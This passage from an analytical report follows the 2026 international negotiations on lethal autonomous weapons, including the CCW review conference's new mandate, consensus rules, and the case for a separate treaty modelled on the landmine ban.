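In February 2026, a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI produced a non-binding declaration, which only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. Hiebert reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that refused. He dates the declaration to 2025, but the organisers had postponed the summit from September of that year. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed a similar document in Seoul in 2024, and China had endorsed one in The Hague in 2023. The refusals in Spain to sign even a voluntary text made a binding one look unlikely.

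At the expert group's March session, however, the number of states ready to negotiate rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to Varella in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, about half of the convention's 128.

The group's chair later told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the session ended in the early hours of the next day. The agreed elements came from the rolling text, which covered the characterisation of the weapons, the application of existing law, prohibitions and limits, other safeguards, and accountability. The group did not decide whether the agreed elements should become binding.

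The ICRC and Human Rights Watch judged different versions of the text. The ICRC called the August draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations in 2027, while Human Rights Watch described the final report as "significantly watered down". The consensus had limits, since Türkiye put its own understanding of the elements on record before joining it, according to a United Nations transcript.

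On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is about 84% of UN members, but the resolution cannot compel the CCW's members to negotiate, and voting for it does not commit a government to a binding treaty.

### What Geneva decided

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners wanted governments to finish a new protocol within a year.

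Shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, the conference agreed on a weaker mandate. The expert group is to use 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the conference's president, Julien Thoni, as saying that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The article gives the replacement as "develop" rather than "elaborate", probably because it relies on a French-language Swiss broadcaster.

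This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument, because delegates can now draft the instrument itself. But they have put off deciding its legal force until 2028, when any one of them can still block a binding text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was right that the possibility of a binding treaty is "still open", as A News quotes her. But the UN will soon lose an influential supporter of a binding treaty, because Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

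Russia led the opposition and used stalling tactics from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report. The United States was reluctant to accept a binding treaty, but diplomats said its delegates had looked for a compromise.

The same account says that European states supported or were ready for a new protocol, then lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The two claims may be consistent, because France and Germany had joined the 2025 statement of readiness to negotiate, which left open whether the result should be binding. About 100 states explicitly wanted binding rules, mostly according to campaigners, and that count may include countries that do not belong to the CCW.

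### The power to say no

The CCW's members decide by consensus, so an objection from any one of the 128 can stop an agreement. This began as a practice, and according to a United Nations record of the 2006 review conference, the members had never taken a decision by vote. The new mandate also calls for consensus, so a majority of the expert group cannot adopt a treaty on its own in 2028.

A single country can also use procedure to obstruct the talks. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure at the CCW's 2024 annual meeting unless the meeting restricted observers, so governments met informally. In November 2026, procedural disputes prevented governments from reviewing the convention's existing protocols.

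In 2003 the CCW adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, although it did not ban any weapon. Antena 3 overlooks this protocol when it says the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. An important advantage of requiring consensus is that it gives Russia, China and the United States a reason to take part. A treaty they accepted would cover far more of the world's military research than one they ignored.

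### Could willing states write their own treaty?

Governments have negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW before. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, and they adopted one less than a year later, in September 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined. Governments followed a similar route to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. At a CCW meeting in 2007, Norway reminded members that the UN secretary-general had repeatedly asked for a binding agreement on those weapons, according to a United Nations (2007) record.

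The landmine treaty is a close precedent because an anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon that targets people. Most countries have therefore already banned one weapon of the kind that the ICRC wants to prohibit. The treaty also influenced some countries that did not join it. The United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines, and legal international trade in them almost disappeared.

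But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Governments may be even less willing to give up autonomous weapons, which many military planners regard as central to future wars. Compliance with a ban on them would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count mines as an army destroys them, whereas an army could turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one with a software update.

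Supporters of a treaty could also use the UN General Assembly, where all 193 members take part and a majority can adopt a text. Governments adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a separate conference. The Assembly could also cover police use and the spread of weapons to armed groups, which the CCW talks largely leave out. Bruun and colleagues report that most states still preferred the CCW in 2025. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

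A separate treaty is more likely to produce a clear ban within a few years, because its supporters could negotiate it without the countries that oppose a ban. It could still affect those countries through export rules, joint operations with allies and pressure on manufacturers. It would do little at first to restrain Russia or the United States, and it would be much weaker if Britain, France and Germany also stayed out.
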